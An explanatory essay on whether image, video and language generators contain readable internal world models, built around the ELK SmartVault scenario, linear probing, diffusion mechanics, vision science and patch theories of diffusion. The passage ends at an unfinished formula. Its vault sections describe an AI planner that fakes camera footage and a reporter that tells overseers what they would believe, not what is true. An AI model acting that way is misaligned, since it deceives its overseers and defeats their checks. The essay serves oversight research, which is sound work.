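# Do generative models learn world models that an overseer could read?

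## What an overseer would need to read from a generator

Generative models, or generators, are neural networks that produce images, video or text, or predict how existing footage or writing continues. Their output is mostly coherent. For example, shadows fall on the correct side of objects, a ball that rolls behind a box comes out the other side, and a character who has put down a cup is no longer holding it. This may be because the network forms a description of the scene in its inner layers and produces the output from that description. If so, an overseer, meaning the person or process that judges what an AI system has done or predicted, might be able to read the description directly and find facts that the output leaves out.

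### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, describes a case in which an overseer would badly need this. A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. It has a camera and many actuators. Operating the actuators together is too complicated for a person, so an AI system does it. The core of that system is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate samples of predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure goes through many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage rates well.

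Some action sequences keep the thief out. Others lose the diamond but leave a fake on the pedestal, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. In the retelling in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the lens. Because the ratings depend only on the footage, the search does not favour plans that protect the diamond over plans that fake its presence. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, because a complex enough plan might defeat them all and an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is already in a bad position.

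Some benign robot planners already have this structure. In *Learning What Actions Change* (2026), five versions of a robot's control policy each propose a sequence of actions. A video model generates the footage that would follow each proposal from the current camera frame, and a separate model estimates from each video how likely the task is to succeed. The robot carries out the best-scoring sequence, then plans again. On one type of robot, training the video model to match the effects of actions more closely raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, lists several other systems that generate the consequences of candidate plans and rank them by a score. A planner that scores only generated video would count an object as grasped even if it only looked that way in the video.

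### Predictor and reporter

Christiano and colleagues argue that the missing fact must be somewhere inside the predictor, because the hack must affect the predictor's computation if it correctly forecasts what a hacked camera will show. They propose adding a reporter, a second output on the same network. The reporter would share the part of the computation that infers what is happening, and would answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. They use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents, including what the overseer cannot check.

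The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases, where a weak AI operates the vault, any tampering is clumsy enough for people to notice, and people supply the right answers. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering correctly when the AI's plans become too clever for people to follow. But at least two quite different reporters would do well in this training.

Christiano and colleagues describe two ways to answer questions about a diamond, using a simplified predictor that stores what is at every position in space. People think in coarser terms, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's pack, or out of the country. A *direct translator* looks up where the predictor has placed the diamond and converts the coordinates into those terms. A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

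| Situation | Label from a human | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe and visible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| Clumsy tampering that people notice | No | No | No |
| Tampering that nobody can notice | No reliable label | No | Yes |

The two disagree only in the bottom row, and no such case can be in the training set. They give the same answers everywhere else, so their training loss is the same and the training data don't favour either one. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

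Better labels can expose some unreliable reporters, but not all of them. Suppose a person operates the vault herself, devises a way to fool the people watching, and then labels the footage. She knows that the diamond is gone, so a reporter that imitates the watchers gets answers wrong. But a reporter that reasoned as well as possible with human concepts would check for every trick a human operator could devise, so it would match her labels too. It would fail only against a plan that depends on something outside human understanding, such as an attack that corrupts the vault's memory chips through a physical effect unknown to people.

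A preference for simple reporters looks more promising as long as conversion takes little computation, as Astral Codex Ten explains, because the predictor has already located the diamond and the translator only has to convert the result. If the predictor represents the room atom by atom, finding "the diamond" in it could take more computation than simulating a person, and then the preference for simplicity selects the wrong reporter.

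All of this reasoning is about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails, however unlikely. They show that the checkable cases do not rule out a human simulator. Finding out how often real training produces one requires experiments, which came later.

### How the generators work

Image, video and text generators compute different things on the way to an output, so what an overseer could read differs between them.

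Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced latent diffusion in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They first train an autoencoder to compress an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and to rebuild the image from it with little visible loss. With a reduction of eight in each direction, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. They then train a diffusion model that works only on this grid. It receives a latent mixed with random noise, along with the noise level and usually a text prompt, and learns to predict the noise by minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and the true noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a portion of the predicted noise at each of tens or hundreds of steps. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the final latent into pixels in a single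 pass.

At every step, an overseer can also calculate the model's guess at the finished result, called the clean estimate. In the notation of *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026), a noisy input is z = t·x + (1 − t)·ε, where x is the clean data, ε is the noise, and t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (clean). Many recent models predict the "velocity" v = x − ε. Adding (1 − t)·v to z recovers x, so doing this with the predicted velocity gives the clean estimate. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the training objective makes this estimate an average, the expected clean data given the noisy input. Early in the process, when many different pictures are still possible, that average is blurry. The clean estimate is useful to an overseer because it takes almost no extra computation, and facts already visible in it can be read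 without a probe.

*Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, identifies the latent diffusion transformer as the dominant design for video. Its autoencoder compresses time as well as space, and the program cuts the compressed latent into small patches, each of which becomes a token, the unit that a transformer processes. *Wan* (2025), a technical report, describes a widely studied video generator of the same name in which every four frames after the first share one latent frame, height and width shrink by a factor of eight, and each patch covers two by two latent cells. A clip of 81 frames at 1280 by 720 pixels therefore becomes 21 × 80 × 45 = 75,600 tokens. Inside each layer, or block, attention lets every token take in information from every other token, including those from later frames, so the model refines the whole clip at once from noise instead of drawing one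 frame after another. Video generators usually use an autoencoder, but *JVT* (2026) applies diffusion directly to the video's pixels.

A language model's program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network outputs a probability for each possible next token given all the earlier ones. The program picks one, appends it, and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Some video generators work the same way, with tokens that stand for pieces of video. Training on this task rewards likely continuations, whether or not they are true. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of text about a broken mirror, which often goes on to mention seven years of bad luck. A model that continues the text that way may also, in answer to another question, correctly call the belief a superstition.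 So an overseer can't assume that a generator's sentences report what it represents, even when they are easy to read.

### Activations and probes

As a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The version of Wan that *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) examines has 30 blocks, each producing 1,536 activations per token. At that size, the clip of 75,600 tokens would produce about 3.5 billion unlabeled activations in one denoising step.

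A probe is a small model that predicts one chosen fact from these numbers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version, which uses only a weighted sum:

y = Wh + b

Here h is the list of activations, W has a row of weights for each quantity to predict, with one weight per activation, b is a constant, and y is the prediction. For a quantity such as speed, y is the answer. For a choice between categories, a further function turns the values of y into probabilities. Fitting the probe means choosing the W and b that minimize error on labelled examples, while the generator stays unchanged. The probe is restricted to a weighted sum because a large, flexible probe might calculate the fact from scratch, and its success would then reveal little about the generator.

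Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) carry out this procedure in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*. They render 200 short videos of a rolling ball in a physics simulator, so they know the ball's exact speed in each one. They compress each video, add a chosen amount of noise, run a single denoising pass and record the activations in every layer. To get h, they average the activations of the tokens that cover the ball. Then they fit a linear probe with a penalty on large weights to reduce overfitting.

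That precaution is not enough by itself. With 200 videos and more than a thousand weights, a linear probe without such a penalty can usually match its training labels perfectly even if the labels are random. What counts is how it does on held-out cases, which played no part in the fitting. Kneifl and colleagues hold out entire videos, because two frames of the same video are so alike that a probe fitted on one has practically seen the other. A fact is decodable if a probe can predict it from activations on such unseen cases. The usual scores are these:

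- R², for quantities. It equals 1 minus the probe's summed squared error divided by the summed squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe gets 1, and a probe no better than the average gets 0. Bad probes can fall below 0.
- Held-out accuracy, for categories: the share of unseen cases the probe gets right. It needs a comparison with the base rate. If the diamond is present in 95 cases out of 100, a probe that always answers "present" reaches 95%.
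- AUC (or AUROC), for yes-or-no facts. It is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does the probe that always answers "present".

A probe is in effect a very small reporter, and it has the same problem. If its labels come from people who watched the footage, the probe can score well by finding only what the footage shows. A simulator provides labels that do not depend on what people can see, but only for scenes that somebody can simulate.

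### What would count as a world model

The phrase "world model" has two uses that are easy to confuse. In robotics and reinforcement learning, it usually means an entire predictive system. *World Models* (2026), a survey, defines it as an internal model that predicts how an environment changes and how that change depends on an agent's actions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, break it into observation, state and dynamics. The state S is a compact summary of the situation, and the dynamics are a rule S(t+1) = f(S(t), A(t)) that gives the next state from the present one and an action A. They point out that most video generators have no variable S in their design and treat the sequence of past frames as the state.

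The other use of "world model" refers to something inside the network, and it is the one that matters to an overseer. The scene state is the set of facts about the depicted or described situation, such as positions, depths, speeds and who holds what. A world model in this sense consists of an internal state that tracks the scene state and rules for how that state changes, both of which the generator uses to produce its output. A system can be a world model in the robotics sense without containing one of these. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table, but contains no model of the game.

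Their own definition builds on probes. A network contains a world model if some simple function, for instance a linear probe, maps its activations onto a simplified version of the world that is itself simple to state, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's place on a floor plan. They leave the effects of actions aside, so this is a weaker requirement than the one above. They also add conditions that exclude trivial cases, and most of the evidence on generators can be sorted by five questions close to theirs:

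1. Is the scene state decodable from the activations?
2. Did the generator build it, or was it in the input already?
3. Does the generator use it?
4. Is it consistent across situations?
5. Does it cover facts that the output does not show?

Decodability is the easiest to test, but a good score shows less than it seems to. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks' inner workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept a successful probe as evidence that information is present, but not that the model relies on it. They also warn that a failed probe doesn't show the information is absent, because the probe may have been too simple for the form in which the network stores it.

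A network can also pass information through unchanged. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it straight from the input, and they show that the input can easily contain more information than it appears to. By a theorem of Floris Takens, a long enough series of single measurements from a system with many variables generally suffices to reconstruct the full system. If a network takes in such a series and a probe finds the full system in its activations, the network may have only passed along what was already in the input. To check for this, one can fit the same kind of probe to the input and compare the scores.

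Showing that a model uses a fact it represents requires an intervention, because one part of a layer might hold a perfect map of the room while later layers draw only on another part. In 2017, Alec Radford and others trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether the review was favourable. When they fixed that unit at one value, the network wrote positive text, and at another value it wrote negative text. A fact is editable if changing it in the activations changes the output as a real change in the scene would.

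Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect little consistency. They speculate that general-purpose systems will have at most "local" world models, which work for some kinds of input and not for others. They also consider it possible that many networks mix a partial model with assorted rules of thumb. This would be a serious limitation for the vault, because the plans that matter most are least like the cases used to fit the probe.

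The vault example raises the question about hidden facts. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use a related condition, calling a world model "emergent" if no simple function could recover it from the output. An overseer needs a stronger condition. Depth in a photograph may be hard to recover with a weighted sum of pixels, but anyone can see roughly which object is nearer. If a taped photograph hides the absence of a diamond, no method could recover that fact from the footage, so a readout of it would have to come from the activations.

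### Who can look inside

An overseer can do none of this without access to the activations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes several levels of access to a model, from an app that only accepts typed requests, to weights that anyone can download and run. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) explains that open-weight models give researchers full access to internal states, while closed models give them text and sometimes output probabilities. So the published probing evidence comes mostly from open-weight models. Kneifl and colleagues use Wan, CogVideoX and Open-Sora, and *The Invisible Hand of Physics* uses Wan, CogVideoX and LTX-Video.

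An overseer who works at a company can probe its closed models directly, but everyone else has to extrapolate from open ones. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such extrapolation is for language models in *Surrogate Fidelity*, using eleven models from four families. Models that gave the same answer often differed in which parts of the input the answer depended on. Finding a scene state in Wan is therefore weak evidence that a closed generator with equally good footage has one too.

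## What to expect from theories that explain perception by generation

The study of vision gives one reason to expect a scene description inside a generator. Many vision scientists think that people and animals see by working out which scene would have produced the light that reaches their eyes, an idea called analysis by synthesis. If they are right, seeing depends on knowledge of how scenes produce images, and a machine that generates convincing images might have learned the same knowledge.

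### Perception as inference

In the 1860s the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference. The eye supplies an ambiguous pattern of light, and the mind settles on a cause for it without conscious reasoning. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues, 2024) quotes Helmholtz's rule that people imagine whatever objects "would have to be there in order to produce the same impression". The pattern is ambiguous because projection flattens the scene, objects hide one another, backgrounds are cluttered and lighting varies (Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille, 2004, *Object perception as Bayesian inference*).

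Yuille and Kersten (2006), in *Vision as Bayesian inference*, treat the problem as one of probability. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible scene once the image is known:

p(scene | image) ∝ p(image | scene) × p(scene)

The term p(image | scene) is the chance that this scene would produce this image, so it describes a generator. The prior, p(scene), is how common the scene is. Multiplying the two for every possible scene, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the posterior, p(scene | image), the chance of each scene given the image.

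A picture of a grey disc that is light at the top and dark at the bottom could show either a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. Suppose that bumps and dents are equally common, light comes from above 90% of the time, and shape and lighting are independent.

| Scene | Prior | Chance of this image | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump, light from above | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Bump, light from below | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
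| Dent, light from above | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Dent, light from below | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The probability of a bump is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. The preference for a bump comes entirely from the assumption about light. If the picture is turned upside down, the same calculation gives a 90% chance of a dent.

Four scenes are easy to check one by one, but a photograph has far too many possible explanations for that. Yuille and Kersten therefore propose that fast processing of edges and textures suggests objects, and a generative model then tests how well each suggestion explains the image. A few bars might suggest an E, an F or a set of parallel lines, and F is the best explanation if it accounts for almost all of the bars. In one of their photographs, a face detector finds a face in the bark of a tree, but the system rejects it because a model of bark explains that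 part of the image better.

An overseer could easily read such a system's conclusions, but only because its designers chose the categories, such as face, letter and texture, and trained the models of faces and text on labelled examples. Yuille and Kersten also point out that Bayesian inference doesn't always need synthesis. When the early cues are strong enough, the system can accept a suggested interpretation without generating anything.

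### Machines that learn to generate and recognise

The Helmholtz machine, which Peter Dayan and others described in 1995, learns its own hidden variables instead of getting them from a designer. It has a generative network that runs from hidden variables down to an image, and a recognition network that runs from an image up to hidden variables. Finding the probability of an image exactly would mean adding up every combination of hidden variables that could have produced it, and there are exponentially many. The recognition network avoids this by supplying a guess, q(c | image), about the hidden causes c. Training then raises a quantity that can never exceed the true log probability:

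log p(image) ≥ Σ q(c | image) × log [p(image, c) / q(c | image)], summed over c

The two sides are equal when the guess matches the true posterior. Raising the right-hand side therefore improves the generator and pushes the recognition network towards inverting it.

*The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks* (Hinton, Dayan and colleagues, 1995) gives an approximate way to do this. In the "wake" phase, the recognition connections set each layer's activity from real images, and the generative connections learn to reconstruct each layer from the one above. In the "sleep" phase, the generative connections produce an invented image, and the recognition connections learn to recover the hidden activity that produced it. The procedure needs no labels, but it also doesn't require the hidden variables to describe a scene. They can be anything that helps to account for the images. In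 2006, Yuille and Kersten noted that researchers had applied the approach only to simple visual stimuli.

In *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network*, Kulkarni and colleagues (2015) wanted hidden variables that people could interpret. They trained an autoencoder on computer-rendered faces and chairs. For faces, they sorted the training images into batches in which only one factor changed, such as the angle of the head or the direction of the light. During each batch they let one chosen part of the compressed code vary and held the rest at its average, so that part had to represent the change. According to *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (2016), the resulting code separates an object's own properties from its lighting and position. The researchers didn't give the network numerical values for the head's angle, but they did choose which factors it would learn to separate.

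The generative query network, described in *Neural scene representation and rendering* (Eslami, Rezende and colleagues, 2018), needs less guidance. It receives a few images of a simulated room and the camera position for each. A representation network turns each image into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. A generation network then has to draw the room from a new camera position, using only the sum. Because the representation network isn't given the new position, it has to keep whatever information might be needed to draw the room from any position.

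After training, the model could predict other views of an unfamiliar room from a single image, using a representation as small as 256 numbers, and its predictions were mostly indistinguishable from the true views. Eslami and colleagues argue that this is possible only if those numbers encode the objects, their positions and colours, and the light. They also found more directly that changing an object's colour, shape or size, or the position of the light, shifted the representation in a similar way in different rooms. The pattern was weaker for object positions. They then trained a separate generator to draw a map of a maze from the representation, and its maps were highly accurate. This is good evidence that the representation contained the layout, though a whole generator can extract much more than a linear probe can.

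For comparison, Eslami and colleagues looked at variational autoencoders, which learn to rebuild the image they receive. These grouped images mostly by the angle of the walls, whereas the query network grouped different views of the same room together. Eslami and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders represented the pictures instead of the scenes. A still-image diffusion model is closer to the autoencoder in this respect, because it never has to draw the same room from a second position. Video generators often have to, because many of their training clips come from moving cameras.

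### Evidence from brains

If brains perceive by generating, that would at least show that the method works on natural scenes. Peters and colleagues are split about evenly between scientists who think the brain inverts a generative model and scientists who think it is discriminative, meaning that it maps images directly to the facts an animal needs without computing how a scene would look.

The speed of human perception favours the discriminative view. People can understand a good deal of a picture shown for 50 milliseconds or less before another replaces it, and they can classify pictures in 150 to 200 milliseconds. That leaves little time for repeated guesses and checks. Supporters of the generative view reply that these experiments mostly use clear images, for which prior knowledge adds little. Harder images take longer, which fits an iterative process, although a discriminative network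 with feedback connections can also explain the delay.

People can also see the shape of an object that is completely covered by a cloth. A system with a model of how cloth falls could work backwards from the cloth's shape to the object's. But in a 2023 experiment that Peters and colleagues cite, the model that best matched human judgements combined a physical generative model with features from a discriminatively trained network. It did better than versions that used only one of the two.

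Brain activity without input offers another test. If a brain's model fits its surroundings, the average of its posteriors over everything it normally sees should equal its prior. In the disc example, half the pictures give a 90% chance of a bump and half give 10%, which averages to the prior of 50%. Recordings show that long after an animal's eyes first open, spontaneous activity in its visual cortex becomes statistically indistinguishable from the average activity that images evoke. Peters and colleagues count this match as a prediction of the generative view, but nobody has established whether a discriminative network would show it too. They conclude that many results commonly cited for either view also fit the other.

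More specific evidence comes from face patches, a chain of face-selective areas in the macaque brain. Neurons in the middle patches respond to faces seen from particular angles. Further forward, most neurons respond similarly to a view and its mirror image, and at the front they respond to identity from any angle. In 2020 Ilker Yildirim and colleagues built a network that reverses the steps a graphics program uses to draw a face. *A new model of vision* (Trafton, 2020) reports that the network's activity correlated well with electrical recordings from face-selective regions in nonhuman primates.

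Yilmaz, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Multiarea processing in body patches of the primate inferotemporal cortex*, extended the work to bodies. According to Yale Scientific, they used recordings of single cells in two body-selective areas of macaques' brains, made while the animals viewed computer-generated monkeys in different shapes, postures and viewpoints. They compared this activity with that of a network trained to recover the settings of the graphics model, and concluded that the areas carry out inverse graphics.

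A match of this kind is hard to interpret, because other mechanisms can produce similar responses. The mirror-image pattern also arises in ordinary convolutional networks, as *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* reports. Nam, Sato and colleagues (2021), in *View-tuned and view-invariant face encoding in IT cortex*, use selected fragments of natural images to explain responses to faces, and Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues (2022), in *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, trace responses to identity to local features. Also, an inverse-graphics network learns from rendered images but renders nothing when it processes a new one. Even a perfect match would therefore be evidence that the brain recovers scene variables, but not that it generates images to find them.

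In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) trained six networks with the same basic architecture on different tasks. They compared the networks' predictions with the judgments of 864 people, who ranked pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked. On randomly chosen synthetic faces seen from the front, no network predicted the rankings significantly better than any other, so the researchers searched for pairs on which the networks' predictions differed.

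On those pairs, a network that had learned to recover the settings of a face-rendering program clearly beat both an identifier and an autoencoder trained on the same kind of synthetic faces. But an autoencoder trained on real photographs also did well, and when the faces were turned to different angles, it and the inverse-rendering network did best. Its training didn't specify which variables describe a face, so its success suggests that varied natural images can supply some of what Kulkarni and colleagues had to build in. However, the experiment measured only the ranking of similarities, so it doesn't show that one could decode head angle or lighting from the autoencoder.

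Predictive coding is the proposal that neurons at each level of the visual system predict the activity of the level below, receive the error in return, and adjust until the error is small. *Local minimization of prediction errors drives learning of invariant object representations* describes an artificial network of this type. The researchers showed it an image until its activity settled, blanked the input, and sent the activity of a chosen area back down through the network, which reconstructed the image. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* reports activity consistent with such error signals across the face patches of two macaques.

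Some arrangements of shapes make people see an edge where none exists, called an illusory contour. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* reports that researchers used light to stimulate neurons that encode these contours in primary visual cortex. With no image present, the rest of the local network filled in the contour's activity pattern. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it concerns an edge and not a whole scene. Peters and colleagues note that a network trained only for recognition could also learn to fill in missing lines.

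### From perception to today's generators

In most of these systems, the scene variables came from outside the images. Yuille and Kersten describe categories that people chose, Kulkarni and colleagues sorted their images by factor, and the face and body networks learned to recover the settings of a graphics program. In animals, evolution favours brains that distinguish what matters for survival. A typical image diffusion model gets pictures and captions. The captions cover some of the contents but rarely include depths or the direction of the light. Training rewards the model for removing noise, and there is no recognition network to recover the causes of the picture.

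The discs show that pictures may determine little about the world that produced them. If light comes from above 90% of the time, discs with a light top make up 0.45 + 0.05 = 50% of the pictures. The share is the same if light comes from below 90% of the time. A generator could therefore reproduce the pictures from either world perfectly by drawing each kind of disc half the time, without representing bumps, dents or light at all. Photographs contain more clues, such as cast shadows, which rule out many alternatives, but the general problem remains. Peters and colleagues distinguish a statistical world model, which captures how probable different images are, from a causal one, which captures how the world produces them. Training on images directly rewards only the statistical kind.

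Even a generator that models causes might use unfamiliar ones. Peters and colleagues imagine a graphics program that draws a bear from its size, distance and type, and another that draws identical pictures from the positions of thousands of points on the bear's surface. No one could tell from the pictures alone which program made them. An overseer who looked inside the second program would find no variable for "bear". Christiano and colleagues feared a similar problem, that a predictor might represent the vault atom by atom.

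There is still a good argument for expecting some scene variables in a diffusion model. Write x for the clean image, z for the noisy one and s for a possible scene. The ideal clean estimate then obeys this identity:

E[x | z] = Σ p(s | z) × E[x | z, s], summed over s

A perfect denoiser gives the same result as a system that works out how probable each scene is, makes its best guess at the image for each scene, and averages the guesses by those probabilities. Inferring the scene would help most when the noise is heavy, because noise wipes out fine detail first and leaves only faint evidence of the layout. It might also reduce how much a network has to learn. A surface reflects light the same way indoors and outdoors, so a network that represents surfaces and light separately can reuse what it has learned. But this equivalence only determines the output of a perfect denoiser, and a real network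 could approximate that output in another way, such as by combining familiar patches.

Theory therefore supports the claim that a good generator can contain scene variables, and that inverting a generator that has them recovers them as far as the image allows. It does not imply that training must produce such variables, or that people would recognise them. Inversion recovers whatever variables the generator has. For example, standard programs can already run a diffusion model backwards from a finished picture to recover a pattern of noise from which the model would generate that picture.

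Even a perfect inversion might not expose the fake diamond in the vault. If a taped photograph produces the same footage as a real diamond, the footage can't distinguish them, so the answer depends on the prior. If real diamonds are 99 times as common as taped photographs, Bayes' rule gives a 99% chance that the diamond is there. The predictor also receives the planned actions, which could reverse that answer if the predictor's internal state reflects their effects.

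## How a generator can do well without modelling the scene

Training scores a generator only on its output. If a method can produce good output without an internal description of the scene, an overseer who looks inside the generator may find nothing useful to read. Theorists have fully described such a method for small image generators.

### Assembling pictures from patches

A denoiser is the part of a diffusion model that estimates the clean image from a noisy one. A perfect denoiser for all possible photographs would give the same estimates as a system that inferred scenes. But a real model trains on a finite set of images x₁, x₂ and so on, and for that set the perfect denoiser is much cruder. It compares the noisy input z with each training image and returns a weighted average:

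clean estimate = Σ wᵢ·xᵢ, with wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖z − t·xᵢ‖² / 2(1 − t)²)

As before, t is 0 for pure noise and 1 for a clean image. The double bars denote the difference between two images over all their pixels. The weights add up to 1, and each is the probability that z came from the corresponding training image. Once z is slightly closer to one image than to the others, that image's weight rises and the next step moves z closer still, until the program outputs an exact copy of that image.

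So a diffusion model that met its training objective perfectly could only reproduce its training set. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, set out to explain how real models fall short of this and still produce sensible new images. They studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. Such a network's estimate for a pixel depends only on a patch of the image around that pixel, and the network treats a patch the same way wherever it lies. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible denoiser with both of these limitations. It works as follows:

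1. For each pixel, take the patch of the noisy image centred on it.
2. Compare this patch with every patch of the same size in the training set, from any image and any position, and weight each one by the formula above.
3. Move the pixel towards the weighted average of those patches' central pixels.
4. Repeat for the next, lower noise level, usually with a smaller patch.

Distant pixels have no input in common, so one corner can come to match a patch from one training image while the opposite corner matches a patch from another. When generation ends, every pixel has exactly the colour at the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. The picture is a mosaic whose pieces fit together locally, and the number of possible mosaics grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

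In Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example, the training set consists of one black image and one white image, and the patches are three pixels by three. A perfect denoiser could generate only those two images, but the local one can generate any pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch centred on it. For example, it can generate a white stripe two pixels wide that runs from top to bottom, because each white pixel's patch contains six white pixels. It can't generate a stripe one pixel wide, because each white pixel's patch would contain only three.

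To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained networks. They fitted only the size of the patches at each noise level. They used four standard sets of small images, of handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and celebrities' faces. The median r² between the formula's picture and the network's was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of a picture can turn into a sleeve regardless of how many sleeves the shirt already has.

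This procedure predicts most of what these networks generate, although nothing in it represents a sleeve, a shirt or a number of legs. The pictures are therefore no evidence that the networks represent such things. The networks may still do so, since two different computations can give the same output, but an overseer would need evidence from the activations to believe it.

### Where attention breaks the fit

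Many generators also have attention layers, which carry information between distant parts of the picture and so violate the theory's main assumption. Kamb and Ganguli compared their unmodified formula with a network of this kind, trained on the everyday objects. The median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 of a formula that copies whole training images. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to have formed a recognisable object from the mosaic that the formula predicted, often by smoothing the background around it. *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models* (Finn, Keller and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to networks with a final attention layer. The paper's analysis suggests that attention arranges local features consistently across the whole image, and a test on a purpose-built dataset confirmed this.

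Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, tested how much a larger generator depends on distant information. They took DiT-XL, a diffusion transformer that generates an image from the name of a category, and let each token attend only to tokens at most three positions away. This limited each token to a seven-by-seven window of the 16-by-16 grid that makes up the image. Given the category "golden retriever", the restricted model produced several small dogs that merged into one another. Each dog was about the size of the window, as the mosaic theory would predict.

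Zhang and colleagues didn't retrain the model after restricting its attention, so some damage was likely in any case. But the damage depended on when they restricted it. The dog was much more coherent when they restored full attention only in the middle of the process, between noise levels of 0.7 and 0.2 on a scale where 1 is pure noise, than when they did the reverse. The model also needed the category label over roughly the same stretch. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a stronger model that works from text, both were needed mainly near the start, when the picture is almost pure noise. These models therefore seem to use the whole image while determining what it will contain, and can fill in much of the rest locally.

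*Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion still generates coherent, high-quality images when every self-attention layer is limited to windows of 13 by 13 positions. This appears to contradict the DiT-XL result, but the two can be reconciled. Stable Diffusion's network also processes shrunken versions of the image, down to 8 by 8 positions in the original model, where a 13 by 13 window covers everything. DiT-XL works at a single scale, so the same kind of restriction cuts off much more of the image.

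Researchers also disagree about where the locality comes from. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, attribute it to the strong correlation between nearby pixels in the images. They show that even the best purely linear denoiser, which has no convolutions, relies mostly on nearby pixels. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, point to earlier findings that networks of different designs, even when trained on separate parts of a dataset, often turn the same noise into nearly identical pictures.

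On the other side, Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained slightly different networks on the same 1,000 face photographs. A network that shrank the image in three stages generated fairly realistic new faces. One with four stages mostly copied the training images, and one with two generated distorted faces. Using fewer filters blurred the results, even though each pixel's estimate could still depend on an equally large area. The small training set may explain part of the disagreement, because the network's design affects the results far more with a thousand faces than with a large dataset. Still, the experiment shows that locality alone isn't enough to explain realistic pictures.

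The patch theory therefore proves that a generator can produce varied and locally convincing images without a world model. It is good evidence that small convolutional networks do so, but much weaker evidence about large transformers. Niedoba and colleagues tested even their improved formulas only on images of at most 64 by 64 pixels, and they designed the formulas to match a network's output, not its inner workings. If the theory fails to explain a network, that doesn't show that the network has a world model. A network that keeps a picture to one dog uses information from the whole image, but it may not represent the dog's depth or the direction of the light.

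### What prediction requires

A different argument applies to any predictor, however powerful. To forecast footage, a model needs only those facts about the past that make a difference to future footage. Computational mechanics, a theory of how systems store and process information, calls the smallest summary that still allows the best possible prediction the causal state. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, use a version for systems that receive inputs from outside, such as camera movements or the actions of the SmartVault. Two pasts h and h′ belong to the same causal state if

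P(future footage | h, u) = P(future footage | h′, u) for every future series of inputs u

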